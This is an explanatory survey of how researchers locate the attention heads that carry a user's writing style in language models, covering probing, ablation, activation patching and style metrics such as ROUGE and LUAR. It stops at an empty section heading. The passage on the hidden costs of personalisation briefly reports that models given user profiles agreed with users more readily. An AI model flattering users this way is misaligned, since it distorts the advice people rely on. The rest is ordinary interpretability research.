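# Attention heads that encode a user's style: how they are located, and what ablation and activation patching show about their causal role

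## Attention heads, user profiles and the causal question

Large language models can imitate a person's writing from samples in the prompt, without retraining or a description of the style. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts, have begun to look for the parts responsible for this imitation. Several recent studies point to attention heads, which are small units that work in parallel. A mid-sized model has about a thousand of them.

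In an invented example, a professor and a student ask the same model to announce that Thursday's seminar has moved to Friday. The professor's prompt includes ten of her emails, which have long, hedged sentences and are signed with her full title. The student's prompt includes thirty of the student's posts, which omit capitals and use many exclamation marks. For the professor the model writes, "I regret to inform you that Thursday's seminar will now take place on Friday." For the student it writes, "ok so seminar's friday now!!" The model's weights and the facts to announce are the same in both cases, and only the text before the request differs.

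The information that makes the replies differ must move from the tokens of the samples (words or pieces of words) to the position where the model is producing its next word. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, only attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The other main component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately. We therefore know without an experiment that some attention heads must matter for the imitation. The open questions are how many heads matter, which ones, and whether they carry style or something broader.

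### What one head computes

A transformer keeps a vector for every token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

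An attention head multiplies the residual stream vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. In the seminar case, a head at the end of the student's announcement might put 0.7 of its weight on exclamation marks in the student's old posts and spread the rest over other tokens. Its output would then consist mostly of what its value matrix extracts from those exclamation marks.

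Elhage and colleagues stress that two parts of an attention head's computation are separable. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves from them. Two users' profiles can therefore make the same head behave differently by drawing its attention to different places or by giving it different content in similar places.

A head's output is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, whereas the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An output matrix maps the one onto the other. The usual description stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix W. If W is cut into slices, one per head, the same multiplication becomes a sum, which Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write as follows:

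MHA(h) = [o₁; … ; o_H] W = Σᵢ oᵢWᵢ

MHA stands for multi-head attention, h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, oᵢ is the output of head i, and Wᵢ is that head's slice of the output matrix. The layer adds this sum to the residual stream, giving h′ = h + MHA(h), and the MLP then adds its own contribution, MLP(h′). (Both formulas leave out a normalisation step.)

Researchers can experiment on single heads because the heads' contributions are summed. Each term oᵢWᵢ is a vector as wide as the residual stream and comes from only one head, so a researcher can set it to zero, enlarge it, or replace it with the term the same head produced for another user, without changing any other term in that layer. Later layers, however, process the altered stream non-linearly, so the damage from removing two heads together may not equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Bair, Xu and colleagues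 (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, assume that the effects roughly add up, because this lets them search for important heads with far fewer runs of the model. They treat interactions between heads as noise.

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two model families common in this research, use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced this design in *GQA* (2023). *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes a model built on LLaMA-3-8B in which 32 query heads in each layer share 8 key-value pairs. Each query head still has its own attention weights and its own slice of W, so one head can be removed alone, but an edit to a shared key or value affects all the heads in its group.

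### What a user profile contains

The professor's emails and the student's posts are user profiles. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, define a profile as a set of past pairs, each consisting of an input (the subject line of an email, say) and what the user wrote in response. They distinguish three ways to fit a model to such a user:

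- **Profile in the prompt.** A search tool picks the most relevant past texts and places them before the request. The model's weights stay fixed.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on the user's texts produces a small set of extra weights for that user, which the system loads whenever the user makes a request.
- **Steering.** The system stores one vector per user, computed from the difference between the model's activations on the user's real texts and on neutral texts that answer the same inputs. It adds this vector to the activations while the model writes.

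In their tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, the extra weights took up 17 MB per user and the steering vector about 0.01 MB. This difference in size explains much of the practical interest in steering.

Most studies of heads use profiles in the prompt because the weights then stay the same for every user. Head 12 in layer 20 is identical for the professor and the student, so any difference in its output must come from the text. Fine-tuning gives each user a slightly different model, so comparing heads across users mixes changed weights with changed inputs. Steering is less useful for explaining how a model produces a style, since the experimenter has added the style by hand, and more useful for testing heads that another method has already identified.

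A profile carries more than style. The student's posts also show that the student writes about football and exams. Style here means how someone says a thing, including tone, phrasing, punctuation and sentence form. A topical preference is a tendency to choose certain subjects or content. LaMP, the standard benchmark for personalised language models, mixes the two. *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes its tasks. In tweet paraphrasing, the profile holds the user's old tweets and the model rewrites a given tweet in that user's manner, so the content is largely fixed and mainly the style can vary. In movie tagging, the profile holds films with the tags the user gave them, and the model picks one of 15 tags, which leaves no room for style. Writing a title for a user's scholarly article falls somewhere between, because a title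 reflects both a habit of phrasing and a judgement about what matters in the article.

Recommendations are an even clearer example of content without style. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) added cultural cues to conversations, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and found that the cues changed which films five models recommended. Something inside the models responded to who the user seemed to be, but it would be odd to call it style when the output was a list of titles and years.

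This mixture of style and subject causes trouble for methods that work on activations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that every entry in a profile combines the user's style with an unrelated subject, and that a search for relevant past texts favours matching subjects, which dilutes the style. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) similarly warns that a model personalised through activations may imitate the topics in a user's history instead of the underlying style. A head that carries the information that the student writes about football would help a model predict the student's next post, and on many measures it would look the same as a head for the student's style.

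### Three claims about a head

Statements such as "this head encodes the user's style" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

*Correlation* is the weakest kind of evidence. The head's activations differ systematically between users with different styles, so a simple classifier (a probe) can identify from them whose profile is in the prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, calls such information decodable and adds that the model may not use it.

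Necessity and sufficiency are causal claims. A head is necessary for a style if removing it weakens the style in the output. It is sufficient if restoring it alone, in a run where the style was missing, brings the style back. Both claims hold only for a stated model, set of prompts, method of removing or restoring the head, and measure of style.

*Specificity* concerns what else the head does. Suppose removing a head makes the reply to the student blander. If the reply also gets the day of the seminar wrong, the head affects more than style. If the reply to the professor becomes blander too, the head may well contribute to style, but it is not specific to the student.

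A toy model shows how a head's output can correlate with the user's profile without being necessary for the model's style. The model has two heads, A and B, and only two coordinates of the residual stream matter, u and v. With the student's profile in the prompt, A adds +1 to u and B adds +1 to v. With the professor's profile, A adds −1 to u and B adds −1 to v. The later layers compute a score, 4v, for how strongly the model favours an informal opening over a formal one. The score is +4 for the student and −4 for the professor.

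A probe on head A separates the two users perfectly, but setting A's output to zero leaves the scores at +4 and −4 because nothing downstream uses u to choose the opening. A might track punctuation for another purpose, such as finding where sentences end. Head B also correlates with style, but it is necessary for the model's stylistic choice, since setting its output to zero brings both scores to 0 and the model no longer favours either opening.

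A small change to the toy model also separates necessity from sufficiency. If the later layers use whichever of u and v is larger in absolute value, removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both brings the scores to 0. Neither head is necessary, but either would be sufficient if restored alone. A researcher who removed heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had anything to do with style.

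Real models show the same gaps. Yan and colleagues object that earlier work, which used probes to read a user's demographic group from a model's activations, showed only that the information was present. In their own experiments, the size of an internal change correlated with the shift in recommended films, at up to 0.87. They still tested for a causal effect by removing the corresponding direction from the residual stream of three models during generation, and this could suppress the shift. How selectively it did so varied widely between models and between attributes such as race and age. Their intervention acts on directions in whole layers, so it does not show which heads produce the effect.

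Quirke's experiments test heads directly, but on arithmetic, comparison and date questions rather than style. In one model, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) for questions about clock times, and by at most 0.486 nats for other kinds of question. Information about the task could be read from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's original activation on the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. By the usual standards, this head was a strong candidate for the one that carries the requested operation.

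Quirke then copied its activation from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control activation from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The head was moving broad context from the prompt, little of it specific to addition. Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and question type, and found no clean transfer in any of the heads he tested there. A head that carries the general content of a prompt will also carry a user profile, so it could pass both a probe and a removal test without being specific to style.

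### A few heads or many components

The sparse-heads hypothesis is that a small number of attention heads account for most of a model's adaptation to a user. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, propose it for users' stylistic and topical preferences together, and call their candidate heads Preference Heads. Izawa and colleagues make a related claim about personas such as "humorous" or "evil", which they induce with instructions rather than samples of a user's writing. They trace these personas to three of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, all in one layer, which they call Style Modulation Heads.

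Work on other abilities makes the hypothesis plausible. Bair and colleagues found that setting as few as five heads to zero could cut performance on a targeted ability by up to 60 per cent while largely sparing unrelated tasks. The abilities they studied include swearing and rhyming, which are closer to style than arithmetic is. They also found heads they call universal, whose removal harms many abilities at once, so a search for style heads that measured only style would pick these up too.

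The rival hypothesis is that style is spread over many heads and MLP layers, each contributing a little. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) offers some general support. It breaks a model's weight matrices into subcomponents. Most of those that produce queries and keys have non-zero weight in every head of their layer, and none is confined to a single head. The paper treats this as indirect evidence, since weight in several heads does not prove that the computation needs them all. The analysis is also not about style. More relevantly, Izawa and colleagues found style-related heads in several layers instead of one in two larger models, and they suggest that greater size spreads such functions out. The larger models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the cause.

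Removing progressively more heads can help distinguish the two hypotheses. If a few heads encode the student's style, removing the right five should turn the announcement into neutral prose, while removing five at random should do very little. If the style is spread across many heads, it should fade gradually as more are removed, and the choice of heads should matter much less.

Style heads may also be necessary but not sufficient, and this intermediate position may be the most likely. Bair and colleagues report that the model did poorly when they kept only the heads specific to a task and removed most of the others, so those heads were necessary but not sufficient. This is a harsher test of sufficiency than restoring one head in an otherwise intact model. Style could easily work the same way. The model has to pick up from thirty posts that the student avoids capitals, but it also has to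 produce a lower-case sentence that still says when the seminar takes place, which involves many more components. A study that found a handful of necessary heads would then show where the cues from the profile enter the computation, but would leave most of the writing unexplained.

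## Measuring whether generated text carries a user's style

Every causal test of a head compares two scores, one with the head intact and one after the researcher removes, replaces or amplifies its output. The test can only show that the head matters for whatever the score measures. If the score counts words shared with a post the user wrote, a head that copies "seminar" from the request will look important, while a head that suppresses capital letters may appear to do nothing.

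### Loss on a fixed text and free generation

A researcher can let the model write an announcement and then judge the result. This is free generation, in which each token follows from those the model has already produced. The alternative is teacher forcing. The researcher takes a text that the user really wrote, feeds it to the model token by token, and records the probability the model gives to each next token. In the Preference Heads study, Zhang and colleagues average these into a loss:

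L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | x, u, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, u is the user profile, and y* is the user's own text of T tokens. A low loss means the model gave the user's actual words a high probability.

Teacher forcing needs only one pass through the model per text and no random sampling, so it is practical to test a thousand heads one by one. But the loss can rise without any change in what the model writes. Suppose the student's real text begins with "ok". With all its heads, the model gives "ok" a probability of 0.60 and the nearest rival, "hi", 0.15. With one head masked, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.25. The loss on this token rises by ln(0.60/0.45), about 0.29 nats, but "ok" is still the most likely token. If the system always picks the most likely token, and that token stays the same at every position, the announcement comes out identical. With random sampling, "ok" would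 open 45 announcements in a hundred instead of 60, which a researcher would notice only over many samples.

A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in the generated text. Suppose the model gives "ok" a probability of 0.41 and "hi" 0.40, and masking a head swaps the two. The loss on "ok" rises by only 0.025 nats, but in free generation the announcement now opens with "hi", and everything after it may be more formal.

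Teacher forcing also exposes the model to some of the style being tested. By the time the model predicts "friday", it has already seen the student's "ok so seminar's" in lower case, and it can continue in lower case from those words alone. A head that picks up the habit from the profile might therefore affect only the first few tokens, and its effect would nearly disappear in the average.

Finally, the loss gives every token equal weight. If masking one head cuts the probability of "friday" from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss on that token rises by 1.10 nats. If masking another cuts the probability of the exclamation marks from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises by 0.22 nats. Ranking by loss would therefore put the head that carries the day of the seminar well above the one that carries the punctuation. Zhang and colleagues select heads by loss but evaluate the resulting steering method by word overlap on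 generated text, so the two stages of their study measure different things.

### LaMP and word overlap

Those word-overlap scores come from the benchmark *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), which has seven tasks built from real users' data. Each example has an input, a user profile and the output the user produced. The average profile sizes in the table below come from *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, which leaves out the email task because that task's data are not public.

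| Task | What the profile holds | Average entries | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | the user's papers | 91 | accuracy |
| Movie tagging | film descriptions and tags | 159 | accuracy, F1 |
| Product rating | reviews and star ratings | 188 | size of error |
| News headlines | articles and headlines | 287 | ROUGE |
| Scholarly titles | abstracts and titles | 90 | ROUGE |
| Email subject lines | emails and subject lines | – | ROUGE |
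| Tweet paraphrasing | tweets | 18 | ROUGE |

Only the last four tasks produce text that could have a style. Their main measure, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that the generated text shares with the user's real text, called the reference. Precision is the share of generated words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of reference words that the model reproduces, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. Both measures are still in use. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) reports them as F-measures against one reference, after reducing words to their stems.

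ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference text, so it can score a bland headline six times as high as one in the user's style. In an invented example, a journalist who likes chatty questions headlined a story "So, Is The City Council Really Closing The Library?" (nine words). One model writes "City Council Closing The Library". All five of its words occur in the reference, so precision is 5/5, recall is 5/9 and ROUGE-1 is 0.71. Another model writes "Wait, Are Local Leaders Actually Shutting Our Library?", which reports the same event in the journalist's style. Only "library" matches, so precision is 1/8, recall is 1/9 and ROUGE-1 is 0.12.

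The usual ROUGE software also converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation before counting matches. "OK, so seminar's Friday now." would get a perfect score against the student's "ok so seminar's friday now!!", even though it loses the lower case and double exclamation marks that made the student recognisable. If masking a head caused that change, the ROUGE score would stay the same.

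Salemi and colleagues' results suggest how much of a ROUGE gain can come from sources other than the user's style. For email subject lines, a small fine-tuned model scored 0.379 with no profile, 0.473 with one random entry from any user's profile, and 0.486 with a random entry from the right user's profile. Choosing the right user's entry by its word overlap with the new email raised the score to 0.586. Using the right user therefore added 0.013, while matching the entry to the email added 0.100, perhaps partly because emails in one thread share a subject line. In tweet paraphrasing, where mainly style can vary, adding the profile slightly lowered the scores of both models tested without fine-tuning, in one case from 0.453 to 0.448. The scores don't show whether these models failed to pick up the users' style or ROUGE failed to register it. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics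 "do not incorporate the user into their evaluation process".

### Recognising an individual author

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested the measures by giving each one a reference text and two candidates and checking whether it rated the right candidate as closer to the reference. Guessing would be right half the time. In one setting, the candidates were human texts of the same kind, such as two blog posts, and only one was by the author of the reference. In another, a language model wrote both candidates, one with a sample of the author's writing in the prompt and one without.

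| Measure | Human texts by two authors | Model texts with and without a sample |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.695 | 0.613 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.700 | 0.631 |
| METEOR (overlap that also credits synonyms) | 0.654 | 0.547 |
| StyleDistance (style embedding) | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| gpt-4.1 as judge | 0.807 | 0.678 |

The right-hand column is more relevant to a study of heads, which compares two texts by the same model. Every measure does worse there, and gpt-4.1's lead over BLEU is within the noise. Some of the errors may come from the generator, because a model given a writing sample in its prompt may not pick up the style. ROUGE-1 ignores punctuation but does surprisingly well on human texts, probably because authors return to favourite words and subjects. The candidates were random selections from each author's work, so subject matter could have helped any of these measures, including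 the judge.

A trained style classifier predicts which author on a fixed list wrote a text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) trains one on human writing and checks whether it attributes a model's imitation to the intended author. The obstacle is getting enough text by each author. Jangra and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation of this kind used at least 50,000 words per author. The student's thirty posts might total a few hundred words. Style scores are also easy to exploit, because a system that ignored the request and returned random sentences by the right author would score very well.

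Authorship-verification embeddings do not rely on a fixed list of features. LUAR, a model trained on millions of Reddit posts, maps texts to vectors so that texts by the same person lie close together, and it works for authors who were not in its training data. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) tested LUAR on blog posts. When single posts were compared, a same-author pair scored higher than a different-author pair 76 per cent of the time. With five posts on each side of the comparison, this rose to 96 per cent. A study of attention heads would therefore do better to pool several generated texts per user than to score each text separately.

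Sawant then had Qwen 3 32B imitate 50 bloggers, and the results complicate the use of LUAR on model output. Two sets of posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and sets by two different bloggers 0.626. The model's imitations reached at most 0.508 with their target, so by this measure they were less similar to the target's posts than another blogger's posts were. They were still closer to the target than to other bloggers, with average similarities of 0.497 and 0.459. For testing heads, this difference is more useful than similarity to the target alone, since it cancels whatever the model's own style adds to both scores. But some of the difference may come from subject matter, because texts written from a neutral summary of a post, with no information about the blogger, already scored 0.484 with the target.

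These results come from a single study by an independent researcher, using blogs from 1999 to 2004. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports the same figures to three decimal places, so it probably describes the same experiment rather than a replication. Sawant's check with a second model covered only ten bloggers, but the imitations again scored lower than strangers' writing.

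Large language models used as judges can assess tone and sentence form together, and gpt-4.1 was the best single judge in Jangra and colleagues' test. Smaller judges can be misleading; Llama-3.1-8B picked the right human author only 26 per cent of the time. Sawant found subtler faults in a judge that listed five style traits from a blogger's posts and then checked new texts for them. Imitations written from a model-made style profile showed 54 per cent of the traits, while the blogger's own posts showed 43 per cent. The imitation method and the judge both asked a language model to name salient traits, so the imitations were in effect written to match the judge's list. The list was also unstable. When the judge made a new list for the same blogger, the overlap between the two (shared traits divided by all traits in either) averaged only 0.22.

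The prompt can also leak the user's style into the generated text. When Sawant used the first sentence of the blogger's real post as the prompt, a judge accepted half of the unpersonalised texts as the blogger's own, compared with 22 per cent when the prompt was a neutral summary. In a study of heads, the text could therefore keep the user's style even after every head that reads the profile was removed, because the prompt would still contain that style.

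Human comparison is the most direct check. A reader could see a few of the student's posts and two announcements, one written with a head masked, and judge which announcement the student more probably wrote. Jangra and colleagues favour such comparative judgements over ratings on a scale because people make them more reliably, but they also note that good annotations are hard to get. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) uses only a small human evaluation, along with ROUGE, METEOR and two LLM judges.

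Sawant found almost no agreement between measures. Across 1,000 generated texts, the correlations between LUAR, the trait judge and a comparison of function words (such as "the" and "of") were all below 0.07. Jangra and colleagues recommend combining several measures, which worked better than using one in their test. Reporting the measures separately seems at least as important for a causal claim about a head, since a head could affect punctuation but not vocabulary.

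### Which features of a text carry style

In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained models to name the author of single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 English novels by 27 authors, and separately to name the genre of sentences from 30 novels in five genres. They then altered sentences from novels that the models had not seen in training and tested whether the models could still name the author or genre. On unaltered sentences from these novels, the two largest models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, were about 6.5 times better than chance at naming the author.

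- **Capitals and punctuation.** Deleting either lowered author recognition slightly and hardly affected genre recognition, which in some cases improved.
- **Names.** Masking proper nouns cost Llama-3 about 9 per cent and Flan-T5 about 4 per cent on average.
- **Function words.** Masking all of them did much more damage to both tasks. Masking the same number of random words did even more, by about a further 8 per cent for Llama-3 and 0.5 per cent for Flan-T5.
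- **Word order.** Shuffling the words was also among the most damaging changes. Flan-T5 fell below a simple classifier that ignores order altogether.

The capitals and punctuation result fits the view that these are personal habits, which average out across a genre's many authors. The word-order result is harder to interpret because the models had learned only from intact sentences, so part of the collapse may reflect their unfamiliarity with scrambled text. Llama-3 had also apparently memorised many of the books, which is a further complication. Before any training on the task, it could already name the author of a third of the sentences, including 88 per cent of those by Dickens. This problem is less likely with a private user's posts than with published novels or old public tweets.

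A researcher could make the same edits to the profile in the prompt and test a head under each version. In one version, the student's posts keep their words but get normal capitals and punctuation. If masking the head now does much less damage than it did with the original posts, the head was probably carrying those surface habits. In another version, the posts keep their capitals, punctuation and function words, but a mask replaces "football", "exams" and every other content word. A style head should still matter here, whereas a head for the student's interests should lose most of its effect. A third version, with the same number of words masked at random, would show how much of the change comes merely from corrupting the text.

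Masking content words would not cleanly separate style from topic. Hicke and Mimno's random-word result implies that content words also carry a good deal of an author's style. If the student writes "footy" where others write "football", masking the word removes both the topic and the student's choice of word.

### Profiles that change something other than style

The difference between a reply with a profile and one without it includes more than the user's style. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions with and without profiles listing such things as age, profession and health. With profiles, the models brought up irrelevant personal details, offered a narrower range of options and agreed with the user more readily. These profiles contained attributes instead of writing samples, but samples reveal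 attributes too. If a measure treats the whole difference as style, masking a head that makes the model more agreeable would count as a loss of style, because it would bring the replies closer to the ones without a profile.

A user's history may also indicate what a reply should say without containing similar text. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such cases. In one task, the model receives synthetic conversations about a person's work and leisure, from which it could infer a personality trait. It must then advise that person after a distressing event, using a coping strategy that psychological research associates with the trait. The conversations don't mention coping, so searching them for similar text helps little.

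Models without the history chose a suitable strategy in 21.5 per cent of cases, and fine-tuned models in 18.0 per cent. Yet fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L from 17.5 to 26.7 (on a scale of 100) and nearly tripled BLEU. The fine-tuned models were generally smaller, which may explain some of their poor choices, but their replies clearly became more like the reference texts without being properly personalised. A head that helped a model produce the usual phrasing of supportive advice would therefore raise the overlap scores here without contributing to personalisation.

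When Jiang and colleagues inserted a sentence stating the preferred strategy outright, the fine-tuned models chose correctly every time. The benchmark is synthetic and tests coping strategies rather than style, so it doesn't show how models handle a user's prose. But the difference between stated and implied preferences matters when choosing a profile for a study of attention heads. An instruction to "be humorous", like those Izawa and colleagues use, states the trait, but the model has to infer it from the student's posts, and different heads may matter in the two cases.

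## Finding candidate heads by probing their activations

A researcher who removes a thousand heads one at a time has to run the model a thousand times on every text. Probing takes far less compute because every head's output can be recorded in a single run. Researchers therefore often start with probes, which show only correlation, to shortlist heads worth testing causally.

### From pairs of texts to a ranked list of heads

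The usual procedure comes from research on truthfulness. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for heads in LLaMA-7B whose output distinguishes true answers from false ones. For style, the same procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect pairs of texts with the same meaning and different styles. The student's "ok so seminar's friday now!!" might be paired with "The seminar is now on Friday."
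2. Run the model on each text and record every head's output at the last token, before the output matrix maps it onto the residual stream.
3. For each head, train a linear classifier on four-fifths of the texts to tell the two styles apart.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining fifth, and rank the heads by accuracy.

The probe has a very simple form:

p(u) = σ(θ · u), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here u is the head's output, θ is a list of learned weights, and p(u) is the estimated probability that the text is in the student's style. Suppose a head's output were just two numbers and the probe learned θ = (1.5, 0.5). An output of (2, −1) would give θ · u = 2.5 and p = 0.92, so the probe would classify the text as the student's. An output of (−1, 1) would give θ · u = −1 and p = 0.27, so the probe would classify the text as neutral.

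Li and colleagues used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. For many heads the probe did no better than chance (50 per cent), but for the best one, head 18 in layer 14, it reached 83.3 per cent on held-out answers. A single probe on all the heads together reached 84.4 per cent, only 1.1 points higher, as one would expect if many of the other heads carried copies of the same signal.

They then shifted the outputs of the top-ranked heads towards the truthful side while the model generated text, a method they call inference-time intervention (ITI). A score that combines truthfulness with informativeness rose from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent when they edited the selected heads, but only to 35.4 per cent when they edited every head. This suggests that the ranking finds useful places to intervene, although a comparison with randomly chosen heads would have been more informative. They chose 48 heads after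 trying several numbers, so that figure does not show how many heads encode truthfulness.

In the pairs above, the probe uses each head's output at the end of a finished text, so a high score shows that the output reflects the style of text the model has already read. To imitate a user, the model must carry the style from the user's profile into text it has yet to write. A closer test would place either the student's posts or the professor's emails before the same request, and record each head at the last token of the request. That token would be the same in both cases, so a head could not separate them by the last token alone, as it could when the student's announcement ended in "!!" and the neutral one in a full stop.

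### DRESS: Shakespeare and the Dream of the Red Chamber

The most detailed application of this method to style is DRESS, which Ma, Xu and colleagues presented in *Dressing Up LLM* (ICLR 2025). They wanted a model to answer questions in the style of Shakespeare's plays or of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel, and mainly used Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

About half of the Shakespeare pairs (2,038) started from dialogue in the plays, and GPT-4 rewrote each reply in plain modern English. The other 1,960 started from ordinary answers to general questions, and GPT-4 rewrote those in Shakespearean English. The researchers added the general questions because characters in a play also ask questions in an old style. The Chinese set had 2,589 pairs from the novel and its screen adaptations and 1,500 from general questions.

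The method assumes that the two members of a pair differ only in style, which isn't always true. In one published example, a travel budget of $2,000 became a purse of "two thousand crowns".

Ma and colleagues trained one probe per head and kept the 64 heads with the highest held-out accuracy. To try to separate style from the other information in these heads, they subtracted each head's output on the neutral text from its output on the styled text for each pair. They stacked each head's differences into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the differences are largest. They kept the top 16 directions for each head as its "style subspace".

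In a toy example with two-number outputs, three pairs give the differences (4, 1), (5, −1) and (3, 0). The first singular direction lies almost exactly along the first coordinate and has a singular value of about 7.1, while the second direction's is only 1.4. Keeping just the first direction preserves the consistent shift of about four units and discards the small variation along the second. But the procedure keeps any consistent difference, whatever its cause. If GPT-4's rewrites were always more polite than the originals, the style subspace would also include politeness.

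During generation, DRESS adds a multiple αᵢ of each direction vᵢ to the head's output:

αᵢ = λ(1 + γᵢ)βᵢ

The term βᵢ is the average difference between styled and neutral texts along vᵢ, and λ sets the overall strength of the edit. The term γᵢ, a cosine recalculated at each token, strengthens or weakens the edit according to how the head's current output differs from its average on styled text.

Ma and colleagues scored 400 answers per style. Style intensity is the percentage of answers that a separate classifier assigns to the target style. The overall score is style intensity multiplied by similarity in meaning to the model's unedited answer and by a measure of fluency. GPT-4 also rated each answer from 0 to 10. Truth Forest, in the table below, is an earlier method that combines several directions.

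| Method | Shakespeare: style | Overall | GPT-4 | Red Chamber: style | Overall | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 98.0 | 25.9 | 8.58 | 93.0 | 22.7 | 7.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5 | 24.5 | 8.08 | 85.3 | 23.5 | 7.19 |
| ITI | 99.5 | 25.5 | 8.60 | 84.7 | 21.8 | 7.64 |
| Truth Forest | 99.3 | 26.8 | 8.73 | 99.0 | 23.4 | 6.96 |
| DRESS with γ removed | 99.0 | 26.9 | 8.63 | 89.0 | 23.8 | 7.71 |
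| DRESS | 99.5 | 28.9 | 8.85 | 97.0 | 29.1 | 7.96 |

DRESS had the best overall score in both styles and also beat prompting and ITI on LLaMA-3-8B. It needs little data. With 1 per cent of the Red Chamber pairs, about 40, it scored 24.7 overall, against 22.7 for the three-example prompt. This matters for personalisation because a user like the student may have only thirty posts. GPT-4's ratings deserve some caution because GPT-4 also wrote half of the texts that define the target and neutral styles.

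We can learn more from these results about how to edit heads than about the heads themselves. ITI and DRESS both use probes to choose 64 heads to edit, so DRESS's lead must come mainly from how it edits them. On the Red Chamber questions, removing γ eliminates more than two-thirds of that lead. Two other methods, which edit whole layers, did worse than ITI in both styles, which is some evidence that editing selected heads helps. However, no method in the comparison edits 64 randomly chosen heads.

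### Style in every layer

Ma and colleagues used probes to detect style to some degree in every layer, though only from some of the heads in each. They found no layer that specialised in style. This seems hard to reconcile with Izawa and colleagues' claim that three heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B modulate style.

The two findings may both be right, because a head can reveal a style while adding very little to a persona's direction. Shakespearean English differs from modern English in vocabulary, grammar and spelling, and the lines from the plays keep forms such as "haue" and "vnkinde". Any head that carries information about which words are in the text can therefore reveal the style, whatever its function. Izawa and colleagues instead rank heads by a Head Contribution Score, which measures how much each head adds to a persona's direction. A private user's habits are also subtler than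 Shakespeare's, so fewer heads might reveal them.

Even so, DRESS weakens one argument that only a few heads matter for style. Keeping the 64 top-ranked heads produces 64 "style-relevant" heads even if the 65th is almost as good. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of edited heads, DRESS's performance stayed stable, while ITI's output lost meaning and fluency, which they attribute to irrelevant content from the additional heads. Neither result suggests a natural boundary between style heads and the rest. Probing can show that style information is widespread, but showing that only a few heads matter requires a causal test.

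### Political opinion as a parallel case

The same difficulty arises in research on political opinion. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-3.1-8B with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. The best probe, on head 19 in layer 30, had an accuracy of 0.90. Layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 also had probes with accuracies above 0.80. Gurgurov and colleagues note that a study by Kim, Evans and Schein from about the same time also found political information in the middle and late layers.

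Gurgurov and colleagues edited the 256 top-ranked heads, a quarter of all the heads in the model, to change its answers to a political questionnaire. The answers moved in the intended direction with all 11 wordings of the English prompt. This shows that the selected heads can jointly influence political answers, but it is little evidence about head 19 in layer 30, which was edited together with 255 others. In Turkish, pushing the model towards liberal answers also raised the average number of irrelevant or refused answers to the 62 propositions from 0.6 to 32.8.

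*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), a newer study of the same model, suggests why the late layers do so well. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained probes to predict the author's party from the residual stream at each layer, rather than from the output of single heads. The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a random Republican tweet is rated more Republican than a random Democratic one, where 0.5 is chance. AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14, and then rose only slightly, to 0.945.

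By layer 14, then, the residual stream already contains nearly all the party information that a linear probe can find. Heads in later layers read from that stream, so their outputs can easily contain traces of party even if those heads didn't compute it. This could explain the high accuracy in layer 30, although Gurgurov and colleagues used different texts and labels.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

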